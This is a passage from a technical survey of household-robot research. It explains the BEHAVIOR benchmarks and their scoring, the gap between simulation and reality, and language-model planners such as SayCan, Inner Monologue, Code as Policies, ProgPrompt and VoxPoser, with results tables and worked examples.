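A robot's success rate and average Q-score can differ widely over many attempts. Suppose that in ten attempts the robot packs the whole lunch twice, leaves out the hamburger five times and does nothing useful three times. Its success rate is 20 per cent. The three useless attempts still score 0.25 each because the basket was on the counter from the start. The average Q-score is (2 × 1 + 5 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.65.

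Some goals can be met in more than one way, so the full definition takes the best of the alternatives:

Q = max over *i* of (number of true conditions in Cᵢ) / (number of conditions in Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is one complete list of conditions that would satisfy the goal. In another activity, the robot has to serve two sausages on one tray and two cherries on another, and it doesn't matter which tray gets which. One list puts the sausages on the left tray and the other puts them on the right. Each list has eight conditions, because it also requires that no sausages are on the cherry tray and no cherries are on the sausage tray. If the robot has put both sausages on the left tray and hasn't touched the cherries, the first list is six-eighths complete and the second two-eighths, so Q is 0.75. Before the robot moves, both trays are empty, so half of the conditions in each list already hold and Q is 0.5.

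Partial credit is useful for comparing agents that never finish a task, and Srivastava and colleagues also used it as the training reward. But it is a poor guide to how useful a robot would be. Every condition has the same weight, so moving the water from the counter into the basket beside it adds as much to the score as opening the refrigerator and finding the hamburger. The lunch definition also has no condition about the refrigerator door, so a robot that leaves it open can score 1. The benchmark has separate measures for problems like this, including the time taken, the distance travelled and the amount of unnecessary change to the house.

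### The first baselines

Srivastava and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on the 12 simplest activities. When the agent controlled its own movements, it ended training with a Q-score of 0 on all 12, meaning it had not met any of their conditions.

The researchers then made the problem easier in several ways to see why the agent was failing. In one experiment, it could choose among six ready-made skills, such as grasping an object or placing it inside another, which motion-planning software carried out. It still scored 0 on every activity except bringing in wood, where it scored 0.13. In another experiment, they started agents one second before the end of a human demonstration. Most still failed, and none succeeded when started ten seconds before the end. The agent did well only when it had complete information about the scene and skills that skipped the physics,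 and even then it consistently finished only two activities.

Variety was another obstacle. The team trained agents on much smaller tasks with a single condition, such as getting one object cooked, and simplified the grasping. These agents mostly learned to handle particular objects in particular places. The cooking agent scored 1 when the object and its starting position were always the same, 0.66 when the position varied, and 0.265 when the object varied too. The score for wiping off a stain fell from 1 to 0.28 and then 0.11. Only the score for soaking an object stayed above 0.9.

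### BEHAVIOR-1K

The team chose the first 100 activities itself, then used a survey for the next version. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose first author is Chengshu Li of Fei-Fei Li's group, asked 1,461 people on Mechanical Turk to rate 2,090 activities from 1 to 10 by how much they would like a robot to do them. Tedious work such as scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked highest and games ranked lowest. The new benchmark consists of the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from the old one.

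The survey is a better basis than the researchers' own guesses, but the simulator limited what participants could choose. Before the vote, the team removed activities that involve other people or animals, take more than a day, or depend on senses other than sight, so nobody could ask for help with tasks such as bathing an elderly parent. Only about 6 per cent of participants reported a disability. The paper names disabled and elderly people as groups who could benefit from robots and whom future surveys might target.

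Many of the chosen activities involve water, cloth or food, which the old simulator handled badly or not at all. The team built a new one, OmniGibson, on Nvidia's simulation software. It models liquids, fabrics, temperature and dirt. More than half of the activities would be impossible without liquids and soft materials. Some processes are too complex to simulate, so OmniGibson uses rules for them instead. Dough in an oven turns into a pie at a certain temperature, and strawberries and ice in a running blender turn into a smoothie. The benchmark has 50 scenes, including restaurants, offices and shops as well as houses, and more than 9,000 object models. In a comparison of images from five simulators, 60 people gave OmniGibson's an average realism score of 3.20 out of 5, against 1.74 for the next best.

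This realism makes the simulator slow. With liquids and cloth switched on, OmniGibson ran at 24 steps a second in a house with 81 objects and 11 in one with 621. At 24 steps a second, a single machine would need more than three years to simulate the 2.5 billion steps of the navigation study.

Chengshu Li and colleagues tested three activities: putting two pumpkins away in a drawer, throwing two bottles and two cups into a bin, and wiping a table with a wet cloth. An agent that controlled its own movements failed every time. An agent that chose among ready-made skills succeeded in 48, 42 and 77 per cent of attempts. When it could also remember its last three observations, it succeeded in 55, 63 and 88 per cent. Memory helped most with the bottles and cups, because a robot standing at the bin cannot tell from the image alone which places it has already cleared. The Q-scores for the agent with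 memory were 0.59, 0.68 and 0.88, close to its success rates.

These much better results depended on two shortcuts. The simulator fixed an object to the gripper as soon as all the fingers touched it, and it moved the robot straight to the end of each motion without simulating the path. The researchers then took the agent without memory and removed the shortcuts one at a time. Simulating the full path made little difference, with success rates of 46, 36 and 73 per cent. When they simulated the grasp as well, the success rate fell to 0 on all three activities.

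### From the simulator to a real apartment

The team also tried the rubbish activity on a real robot, a wheeled Tiago with two arms, in a mock-up apartment in their laboratory. They had scanned the apartment with a phone and built a virtual copy so they could compare the same task in both. The real robot used an object detector and a depth camera to find the bottles and cups.

| Setting | Who chose the skills | Runs | Success rate |
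|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apartment | Trained policy | 50 | about 40% |
| Real apartment | A person | 27 | about 22% |
| Real apartment | Trained policy | 26 | 0% |

In the second row, a person chose every skill, so bad decisions could not account for the failures, yet the robot finished only about one run in five. Grasping caused around 40 per cent of the failures on the real robot, whoever chose the skills. The bottle slipped out of the gripper, or the arm pushed it off the table. Errors also carried over from one skill to the next. The wheels sometimes stopped slightly off target, leaving the object out of the arm's reach. This never happened in the simulator, where the virtual robot always stopped exactly on target. With skills this unreliable, a better planner could have improved the result only a little.

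The trained policy also chose the wrong skill in 44 per cent of its failures, because the real pictures differed from the simulated ones. The real camera captured scenes with both bright and dark areas poorly, and the virtual tables had a different wood grain and shine. Researchers call such differences the sim-to-real gap. The usual remedy is to vary colours, lighting and textures at random during training, so that the real room looks like another variation. The team had altered the training images in a similar way, but not enough. In another test, a policy with memory put an average of 0.64 of the four objects in the bin, while the one without memory put in none and tended to repeat the same action.

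### What the agents had not learned

In the BEHAVIOR experiments, each agent learned one activity from scratch. The pumpkin agent received a reward only when a pumpkin was inside the drawer, with none for opening it, so it had to discover by chance that opening comes first. What it learned was of no use for wiping a table. Nobody had a trained agent that could be reused to learn new housework, but Wijmans and colleagues had one for navigation. It learned two new tasks, exploring a building and getting as far as possible from its starting point, much faster than an agent that began from scratch.

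Fixing objects to the gripper was a reasonable way to study long tasks without first solving grasping. But the policies never had to deal with a slipping bottle, so a high score in the simulator gave little indication of how they would perform on a real table. Chengshu Li and colleagues consider picking up arbitrary objects under realistic physics an open research problem in its own right.

The agents also had no general knowledge of how people do household tasks. A person asked to "put a hot potato slice on the counter" knows to use a knife and a microwave without being told. In ALFRED, Shridhar and colleagues tested a network that received only the overall goal, without the list of steps. It completed 0.1 per cent of tasks in familiar rooms and 0.2 per cent in new ones. A network that received both the goal and the steps did about as well as one that received only the steps, so it was apparently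 not using the goal to work out what to do.

The BEHAVIOR-1K simulator needs data on which of its thousands of objects can be cooked, sliced or used to heat something. For eight such properties, BEHAVIOR-1K used answers from GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to questions like "Can a [object] be cooked?", after checking on a sample that the model's answers differed from people's less than 10 per cent of the time. The agents that trained in the simulator did not have this knowledge and had to learn everything by trial and error.

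## SayCan, a language model that chooses among robot skills

In 2022 researchers began to use the household knowledge in language models more directly, by asking the models what an agent should do next. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) used VirtualHome, the simulator in which a character carries out household activities as lists of steps. It tested whether a model trained only on text could write such lists without training on the simulator's examples.

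### Plans that made sense but did not run

The prompt contained one example activity with its steps, followed by the name of a new activity such as "Get glass of milk". The model continued the text. Huang and colleagues tried this on 88 activities with several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for writing computer programs. Ten people judged whether the steps in each plan would complete the activity. On average they accepted 78 per cent of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model, compared with 70 per cent of plans that people had written. The comparison slightly favours GPT-3, because the people who wrote plans had to use a fixed menu of actions, while the model could write anything.

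The simulator could run only 8 per cent of GPT-3's plans. To run a plan, it had to recognise every action and object, and the preconditions of every step had to hold. "Microwave the chocolate milk" fails because it doesn't match a precise action and object in the simulator. "Open TV" fails because the right command is to switch the TV on. Taking milk from the fridge without first opening the door breaks a precondition. Some smaller models wrote executable plans more often, but mostly by ignoring the new activity and repeating the example from the prompt.

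Huang and colleagues therefore translated each step into the nearest permitted one. They listed all 47,522 steps that the simulator allows and used a second, smaller language model to turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings have similar vectors. When GPT-3 proposed a step, the program compared it with the whole list:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

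Here *u* is the vector of the proposed phrase and *v* is the vector of a permitted step. The value is close to 1 when the two phrases mean nearly the same. At each step the program drew several proposals from GPT-3. It scored each pairing of a proposal with a permitted step by adding their similarity to a weighted measure of the proposal's probability under GPT-3, and picked the permitted step with the best score. It then put that step into the prompt instead of GPT-3's wording, so that GPT-3 continued from something the agent could do. If nothing on the list was close enough, the plan ended. The program also chose the example in the prompt to resemble the new activity.

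| Plans written by | Simulator could run | People judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, own wording | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, translated | 73% | 66% |
| Codex, own wording | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, translated | 79% | 55% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

Translation made the plans much easier to run but somewhat less correct. Asked how to brush teeth, GPT-3 wrote a plan that put toothpaste on the toothbrush and ended with brushing. In the translated plan, the agent found the toothbrush, turned to it, pointed at it and washed it. The translated plan for picking up toys also ended with washing a toy. Translation replaced each step with the nearest permitted phrase, which did not always mean the same thing, and a compound step such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" had no single equivalent. Some plans also stopped too early because the simulator, VirtualHome, lacked an action that the activity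 needed, so part of the loss in correctness comes from the simulator.

The language model received no information about the room. Huang and colleagues compared this to asking a person to write a plan from imagination. They also assumed that some controller could carry out a step like "grab cup". A step on the permitted list could therefore be impossible for a particular robot at a given moment.

### How SayCan picks the next skill

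Google's robotics researchers addressed this problem with SayCan, a system they tested on a one-armed wheeled robot from Everyday Robots. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who has spilled a drink and asks for help. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless if the room has none or the robot can't operate one. Ichter and Hausman, two members of the team, report in *Towards Helpful Robots* (2022) that GPT-3 did suggest a vacuum cleaner, while Google's FLAN model produced an apology for the spill.

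In SayCan, the language model scores a fixed list of robot skills instead of writing its own steps. Each skill has a short description, such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan gives the model the instruction and the opening of a reply, "I would: 1.", and the model calculates how probable each description is as the continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. This probability serves as a measure of how useful the skill would be.

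A second number measures whether the skill can work. It comes from a value function, a network that takes in the camera image and the skill's description and estimates the chance that the skill will succeed from the current situation. In robotics this is called an affordance. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill and runs the skill with the highest product:

score(π) = p(c | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i)

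- π is one skill from the robot's set of skills, Π.
- ℓ is the text description of that skill.
- *i* is the person's instruction.
- *s* is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, as far as the robot can observe it.
- *c* is the event that the skill is completed successfully.
- p(ℓ | i) is the language model's probability for the description, given the instruction.
- p(c | s, ℓ) is the value function's estimate that the skill will succeed if the robot starts it now.

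Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that a skill moves the task forward with probability p(ℓ | i) if it succeeds and makes no progress if it fails. The chance of progress is then proportional to the product. In practice, p(ℓ | i) is the probability of the phrase describing the skill, which depends on wording as well as usefulness. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling or "a" in place of "an" in a skill's description could distort its score. The product is therefore more reliable for ranking skills than for estimating the probability of progress.

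After the robot runs the chosen skill, SayCan adds the skill's description to the prompt as step 1 and scores the whole list again for step 2. From then on, the first number is the probability of each description given the instruction and all the steps so far. SayCan repeats this process until "done", which is listed as a skill, gets the highest score.

The team trained the value function by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using a network to make the simulated images look more like real ones. The reward was 1 if the skill succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the expected reward was the probability of success. The policy that moved the arm was trained separately, by imitation. Operators with virtual-reality controllers recorded 68,000 demonstrations on ten robots over 11 months, and the team added 12,000 successful runs the robots had made on their own. The team used the imitation policy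 because it succeeded more often than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The value function therefore estimated the probability of success for a slightly different policy from the one that controlled the arm.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a person has spilled a cola and asks a robot for something to clean it up. The cola can is in front of the robot, but no sponge is in view. The numbers in this table are invented.

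| Skill | Language model, p(ℓ \| i) | Value function, p(c \| s, ℓ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| pick up the coke can | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The language model gives its highest score to "pick up the sponge", but the value function reduces that score to almost nothing because there is no sponge there to pick up. "Find a sponge" then has the highest product of the two scores. Picking up the coke can would be easy but wouldn't help much, so its product is also low.

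The robot drives to the sponge, and the prompt now includes "1. find a sponge". In the second round, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.80 and the value function might give it 0.90, for a product of 0.72. The robot picks up the sponge, brings it to the person, and stops when "done" has the highest score. Ahn and colleagues show a similar real case on their project page, in which SayCan chose "find a sponge" although the language model alone had scored picking it up higher.

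### Which estimates were learned

In the main tests only the "pick up" skills had a learned value function, and the team had to rescale its output. The raw values for picking up ran from about 0.2, when the skill was impossible, to 0.5, when it had succeeded. SayCan stretched this range to run from 0 to 1:

p(c | s, ℓ) = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), limited to values between 0 and 1

A raw value *v* of 0.35 becomes 0.5, for example.

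For the other skills, the team set the estimate by simpler rules. "Put down" always had an estimate of 1, because the team expected the language model to have the robot pick up an object first. "Go to" and "find" had estimates based on distance. The team assumed that the robot already had the position of every object, so "find a sponge" meant driving to the sponge's position without searching. "Done" always had an estimate of 0.1, which let the plan end when nothing else was possible. Another rule prevented the robot from repeating a skill it had already completed, such as driving to a table it was already next to.

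These rules were reasonable for a study of planning, but they limit what the experiment can show. The system had learned from experience whether it could grasp an object, but not whether it could find one or put one down.

### Tests in a mock kitchen and a real one

The robots had 551 skills, covering 17 objects and seven families of behaviour, such as picking, placing and opening drawers. The main tests left out skills that were too unreliable, including the drawer skills, and skills that longer tasks rarely need, such as knocking an object over. Ahn and colleagues used 15 objects, five locations and 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that need ten or more steps. They ran the tests in a mock office kitchen, where the robots had learned their skills, and in a real one.

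Three people rated each attempt. An attempt counted as a planning success if at least two of them thought the chosen skills were right for the instruction, whether or not the robot carried them out properly. It counted as an execution success if at least two thought the robot had done what it was asked. The main language model was Google's PaLM, introduced that year, which had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

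| Version | Planning success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan with PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan with PaLM, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| SayCan with FLAN | 70% | 61% |
| PaLM scores the skills, no value function | 67% | not reported |
| PaLM writes freely, then translation to the nearest skill | 74% | not reported |
| No planner, instruction goes straight to the arm's policy | not reported | 0% |
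| No planner, instruction replaced by the nearest known command | not reported | 9% |

Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected the planning but made the robot's movements less reliable. Execution dropped most on instructions that spelled out each step, such as picking up an apple and moving it to the trash. SayCan planned 93 per cent of these correctly in both kitchens, but carried out 87 per cent in the mock kitchen and 47 per cent in the real one. In both kitchens, it planned 73 per cent of the 15 longest instructions correctly and carried out 47 per cent. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) gives 74 per cent as SayCan's result on long tasks, but that is the rate for all 101 instructions in the mock kitchen.

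Without a language model to plan, the arm's policy, which had learned short commands, failed on all 101 instructions in their original wording. A second version, also without a planner, replaced each instruction with the most similar known command or sequence of commands. It succeeded on 60 per cent of requests that needed a single skill and on none of the others.

### What the value function added

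Removing the value function lowered planning success from 84 to 67 per cent, or 17 fewer instructions planned correctly. About half of the difference came from two small groups of instructions. One group of 11 tested whether the system considered the current situation, for example by giving the same request when the robot was already holding the can or already standing at the counter. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, compared with two without the value function. The other group had 15 requests for a single skill. SayCan planned all of them correctly, compared with 11 without the value function.

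The value function made no difference on the instructions that spelled out each step. This would be expected if the language model supplies the usual order of a task and the value function corrects that order when the room is not in its usual state. But the groups are small, so a different outcome on one instruction would change a group's result by 7 to 9 percentage points.

The version that let PaLM write freely used nearly the same method as Huang and colleagues' earlier work and reached 74 per cent, ten points below SayCan. Ahn and colleagues also write that grounding "nearly doubles" performance. Ichter and Hausman's published figures fit this description for FLAN, which went from 38 to 70 per cent. With PaLM, a better model, the value function made less difference, though it still halved the number of planning errors.

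The choice of language model mattered about as much as the value function. SayCan made about half as many planning errors with PaLM as with FLAN, and Ahn and colleagues point out that this was the first time an improvement in a language model had led to a similar improvement in a robot. Larger models planned better, but the gains shrank with size. When PaLM wrote plans without a value function, it got 38 per cent of the instructions right with 8 billion parameters, 72 per cent with 62 billion and 74 per cent with 540 billion.

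### Where the plans went wrong

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65 per cent of the planning errors to the language model and 35 per cent to the value function. On long tasks the usual mistake was to stop early, for instance after bringing one of two objects, even though "done" always had an estimate of only 0.1. The language model therefore had to rate "done" more than ten times as high as any skill with an estimate of 1. The robot also handled negation poorly, and might well bring an apple when asked for a snack that wasn't an apple.

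The example plans in the prompt greatly helped SayCan stop at the right point. The team tested their effect in a text-only simulation that supplied made-up affordances for 50 instructions. With no examples, SayCan planned 10 per cent of the instructions correctly, or 52 per cent if the team ignored whether it stopped at the right point. One example raised the 10 per cent to 64 per cent, and the 17 examples in the final prompt raised it to 88 per cent.

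To handle negation, the team had PaLM write a short explanation before it scored the skills, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, PaLM wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and SayCan then chose the skills to do so. The team showed a few such successes but did not measure how often the technique worked. These mistakes came from the language models of 2022, and a better model could remove many of them without any change to the robot.

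The team added the drawers in a separate test. They put the new skills on the list, wrote a few examples for the prompt and used a simple affordance rule that treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot was next to the drawers. SayCan planned all 21 attempts correctly but completed only 33 per cent. The robot often didn't open the drawer wide enough to put anything in, or failed to close it, and it never put away both a coke and a pepsi. Adding the skills to the planner was easy, but completing a task required each skill to work in turn. Everyday Robots described PaLM-SayCan as an experiment and wrote that it was still "a long way from" robots that could carry out any instruction.

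### A fixed list and a model without sight

SayCan can only choose from skills that somebody has already trained. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, still lists this as a limit of the approach. Unlike the trouble with negation, this limit remains even with a better language model. If nobody has trained the robot to wring out a sponge, SayCan can only choose the nearest skill it has.

A long list also takes time to score, because the language model must evaluate every description before each step. The list grows quickly, since each new item in the kitchen adds a "find" and a "pick up" skill. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that this approach scales poorly with the number of objects and skills.

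Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, dealt with this by applying the physical estimate while the language model was still writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, their method multiplies the model's probability for the next token by a score for whether the command so far fits the scene:

p(w₁ … w_N | s, ℓ) ∝ ∏ₙ p_LLM(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, ℓ) · p_G(w₁ … wₙ | s)

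Here w₁ to w_N are the tokens of the command, *s* is the state of the scene, and ℓ is now the person's instruction. p_LLM is the language model's probability for the next token. p_G is the grounding score, which can come from a value function, an object detector or a safety rule. "Pick up" has a high score if the robot can pick up anything, and when the model reaches the name of an object, the score falls for everything the robot can't pick up. The method needs no list of complete commands, but it does need a policy that can carry out freely worded commands, so what the robot can physically do is still limited.

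SayCan's language model also had no visual input. It received the instruction and the steps so far, while the camera image went only to the value function. If the instruction was to throw away everything on the table, the language model had no information about what was there. The value function could only indicate which "pick up" skills looked possible, one at a time. Later models take the image as input.

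The third limit is that SayCan added each skill to the prompt as soon as the robot had tried it, whether or not it had worked. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper, the prompt would still include "2. pick up the sponge", so the most probable continuation would be "3. bring it to you". The value function's estimates for driving and for putting something down did not depend on what was in the gripper, so the robot would probably drive to the person and put down nothing. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high estimate. SayCan chose a new step after each action, but it only partly closed the loop, because the language model was never given the result.

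### Inner Monologue and feedback in words

A few months after SayCan, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gave the language model the missing results as text. Several members of the SayCan team also worked on it. After each skill, other software or a person reported what had happened, and the system added the report to the prompt before the model chose the next step. The model learned the format from examples in the prompt, without further training.

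The simplest report was whether a step had succeeded. If the robot tried to pick up the water and missed, the prompt showed the step followed by "[success: no]", and the next line in the examples repeated the step. Another kind of report listed the objects in view. In one example, someone asks the robot to move a drink from the table to the counter, and the first step is to pick up a water. The scene report lists tea, grapefruit soda and kettle chips but no water, so the next step is to pick up the grapefruit soda. The language model could also ask a person a question, such as which drink they would like, and use the answer.

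In the kitchen, a trained network compared camera images from before and after each skill to predict whether it had succeeded. A second network predicted from the same images which skill the robot had performed. The system reported success only if the first network predicted success and the second identified the correct skill, which reduced false reports of success. People supplied the lists of visible objects.

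The team ran 120 tests with eight instructions in a mock office kitchen. In some tests, people deliberately made a skill fail, so the robot had to try again or change its plan.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects, no interference | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Carrying objects across the kitchen, no interference | 50% | 50% | 75% |
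| Drawers, no interference | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Picking up objects, with interference | 13% | 25% | 33% |
| Carrying objects across the kitchen, with interference | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers, with interference | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| All tests | 31% | 49% | 60% |

When people interfered, SayCan nearly always failed, because it had no explicit way to try again. The reports helped most in those tests, but they also helped when nobody interfered, since skills often fail anyway. Each group contained only a few attempts, so the individual rates are rough. People had written the object lists, so the result with those lists is better than an automatic system would have achieved. When Huang and colleagues tested two object detectors on ten kitchen episodes, one missed 28 per cent of the objects. The other found more, but 60 per cent of what it reported was wrong.

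A test with a robot arm at a table used no human help. An object detector listed what was visible, and a simple rule judged success by comparing an object's final position with its intended one. The arm had to finish a stack of three blocks, or sort fruit and bottles onto separate plates, while the team added random errors to its movements. A version that looked at the table only once, at the start, succeeded in 20 per cent of its runs. Updated object lists raised this to 45 per cent, success reports alone to 40 per cent, and both together to 90 per cent. Each figure rests on only ten runs per task, but the two kinds of report clearly fixed different problems. The object list revealed a block that had been hidden behind another, and the success report led the model to repeat a failed grasp.

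Reports from people could also change the goal. One demonstration task was to put any two blocks into a purple bowl, and the team had made the purple block too heavy for the robot. After a person typed this, the model proposed finding a lighter block and finished the task. It also responded sensibly when someone changed the request midway and later asked it to finish the previous task. Huang and colleagues found these abilities inconsistent when the prompt contained no similar examples.

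Feedback didn't make up for weak skills, since a planner that detects a fallen tower still needs an arm that can build one. In a simulated version of the table, with 50 attempts per task, the best version of the planner kept a list of which parts of the goal were finished. It raised the success rate for putting blocks in matching bowls from 56 to 82 per cent, compared with a planner that was given only the objects present at the start. For stacking all the blocks, the rate rose only from 4 to 26 per cent.

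The reports could also be wrong. If the success detector missed a success, the robot repeated a step unnecessarily. If it reported a success that hadn't happened, the language model chose its next steps based on false information. Sometimes the language model had the right information and still proposed using an object that wasn't there.

Many later systems build on SayCan, as *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) notes. Fewer systems use the observed result of an action to change a later one. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 105 papers on language in embodied agents and found this in 30 of them.

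A report that the grasp failed also leaves out the reason. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* makes this criticism and gives the example of an arm that stops 6 centimetres too high because its estimate of the object's centre is wrong. If Inner Monologue's language model receives only "[success: no]", it can order another attempt or choose a different skill. Another attempt will use the same faulty estimate, which the language model can't correct because it controls the arm only by naming skills.

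## Code as Policies and VoxPoser, language models that write robot programs

SayCan could move a can "a bit to the right" only if someone had already trained a skill for it. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the language model writes a short program instead. The program gets the can's position from an object detector, adds ten centimetres to one coordinate and passes the result to a movement function. The team worked in Google's robotics group, and several members had also worked on SayCan or Inner Monologue.

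### How the model writes a program

The team used OpenAI's Codex. The prompt starts with a few import lines, which list the functions a program may call, such as one that returns the position of a named object and another that picks up an object and puts it on a second object or at a given position. Worked examples follow, each with an instruction, written as a comment (a line the computer ignores), and the code that carries it out. The person's new instruction goes at the end as one more comment, and Codex continues the text with new code.

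To find an object's position, the program runs a detector that can search an image for anything described in words, and a depth camera then supplies the distance. In the tabletop tests, the pick-and-place function lowered a suction gripper until it touched something. Engineers had to supply these functions in advance, as they did SayCan's skills. But the functions accept numbers, so a program can combine them in ways nobody has listed.

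Here is an invented program of the kind that Codex produced:

```python
# put the blocks in a line, evenly spaced.
blocks = parse_obj('the blocks')
left, right = np.array([0.10, 0.30]), np.array([0.40, 0.30])
spots = spaced_points(left, right, len(blocks))
for block, spot in zip(blocks, spots):
    put_first_on_second(block, spot)
```

1. The comment is the person's instruction. The model writes everything below it.
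2. `parse_obj` sends a separate request to the language model, with its own prompt and the names of the objects on the table. If there are four blocks and a bowl, it returns the names of the four blocks.
3. This line sets the two ends of the row, in metres. The instruction doesn't say where the row should go, so the model has to choose.
4. `spaced_points` should return one position for each block, but nobody has written this function yet.
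5. The loop pairs the first block with the first position, the second block with the second position, and so on.
6. The robot picks up the block and puts it down at its position.

Before running a program, the system searches it for functions that don't exist. When it finds one, it sends the function's name and inputs to the language model, with a prompt made for writing functions. The model might return this:

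```python
def spaced_points(start, end, n):
    gap = (end - start) / (n - 1)
    return [start + i * gap for i in range(n)]
```

For four blocks, the gap is 0.30 / 3 = 0.10 metres, so the blocks go at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. If the new function also called a missing function, the system would have the model write that one too, and so on until no functions were missing.

The example program has two faults. With only one block, `spaced_points` divides by zero. If a block already stands at one of the chosen positions, the gripper will put another block on top of it. A programmer could find both by reading the code, which is an advantage over a network that outputs movements directly, but the system itself had no way to find them. Its automatic check only blocked risky software commands, such as importing other programs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell in advance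 whether a program would be correct.

Programs can also contain loops that react to camera images. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", Codex wrote a loop that keeps the robot moving right until the detector finds the apple. By contrast, SayCan's language model could choose a new skill only after the previous one had ended.

### How well the programs worked

Liang and colleagues first tested Codex on 37 small robot-programming problems, such as finding the closest point in a set. When Codex had to write each solution as a single function, 81 per cent passed. When it could call functions it had not yet written, then write them, 95 per cent passed. A smaller version of Codex improved only from 54 to 57 per cent.

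Writing code made the model much better at geometry. The team asked it 51 questions about objects whose coordinates were in the prompt, such as which block was closest to the blue bowl, or where to put three points on a line between two bowls. The model got 35 per cent right when it answered directly, 58 per cent when it first wrote out its reasoning in words, and 98 per cent when it wrote code and Python did the arithmetic.

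In the main test, a simulated arm made 50 attempts at each task, using coloured blocks and bowls. One baseline was CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. In the table, "new" means that neither the type of instruction nor details such as the colours appeared in the prompt or in CLIPort's training.

| Tasks | CLIPort | Language model planning in words | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
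| Several steps, familiar | 79% | 86% | 97% |
| Precise positions, familiar | 97% | not applicable | 89% |
| Several steps, new | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| Precise positions, new | 1% | not applicable | 62% |

The simulator helped CLIPort by stopping it as soon as it had finished a task. Without that help, CLIPort completed only 18 per cent of the familiar tasks with several steps. Code as Policies put all the blocks in a diagonal line in 90 per cent of attempts, although no example showed how, but it put a block "a lot" to one side of a bowl in only 38 per cent. Planning in words did better than code on one task, putting blocks in bowls of a different colour (92 per cent against 60).

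The simulator supplied the objects' positions, so these results measure the programming but not most of the difficulty of perception. On real robots, the team showed an arm drawing on a whiteboard, an arm sorting objects on a table and a wheeled robot working in a kitchen, but did not measure success rates. They write that wrong detections could explain many of the real-world failures. The wording of a search also mattered, since one detector found blocks more reliably when the program searched for a "square".

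### ProgPrompt and its assertions

The block program never checks whether a move has worked. In *ProgPrompt*, Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) had the language model write checks into its plans. Their prompt lists the robot's actions as imports, followed by the objects in the room and a few complete plans written as functions. The model then receives the name of a new function, such as one for putting salmon in the microwave, and writes its body.

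Before a step that depends on a condition, the plan includes an assertion that states the condition and an action to take if it is false. Before the agent puts the salmon in the microwave, assertions check that the agent is holding the salmon and is close to the microwave, and that the microwave is open. If the door is shut, the agent opens it. These conditions work like the preconditions of Shakey's planner, except that the language model writes them.

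Singh and colleagues tested ten tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, running each five times. Plans by GPT-3 fully succeeded in 34 per cent of runs, and plans by Codex in 40 per cent. GPT-3's rate was 28 per cent without assertions, 30 per cent without explanatory comments in the code, and 18 per cent without either. The rates varied by several points from run to run, so the gain from assertions alone is uncertain. The earlier method of translating each step into the nearest permitted phrase completed none of the tasks.

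The scoring accepted only one final state for each task. None of the runs for making toast counted as a success, even though every step ran without error. Some plans were wrong, though. For example, if the agent found an object inside a cabinet, the plan might not include opening the cabinet.

The team also ran the method on a real arm, which completed seven of nine runs. One failure came from the gripper, and in the other the model mistook a soup can for a bottle. The plans for the real arm had no assertions, because the equipment could not reliably track the state of the table, whereas the VirtualHome simulator provides that information exactly. Assertions are probably most useful on a real robot, where grasps slip, but they work only if the robot can detect when a condition is false.

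### VoxPoser's maps of where to go

Code as Policies and ProgPrompt mostly relied on a ready-made movement for picking things up and putting them down. Fei-Fei Li's group wanted a language model to specify the movement as well. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the space around the robot into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, called voxels, and GPT-4 writes code that gives each cell a value. If the instruction is to open the top drawer and watch out for a vase, the code calls a detector to find the drawer handle and the vase. It then gives high values to the cells near the handle and marks the cells around the vase as places to avoid. Other grids set the gripper's angle and speed and whether it is open.

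A motion planner then looks for the best path through the map. For each step of a task, it solves this problem:

minimise F_task + F_control, where F_task = − Σⱼ V(pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the cell the gripper occupies at point *j* of the path, and V is the value of that cell, so a path through high-value cells has a low cost. F_control adds a cost for factors such as effort or time, and the path must obey the physical limits of the robot and the scene. In some tasks, the object the robot moves takes the place of the gripper in the formula.

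The planner in effect values each cell at twice its attraction minus its avoidance. With invented numbers, a cell right beside the vase might have an attraction of 0.6 and an avoidance of 0.9, for a value of 0.3. A cell on a detour might have an attraction of 0.5 and no avoidance, for a value of 1.0, so the planner would choose the detour.

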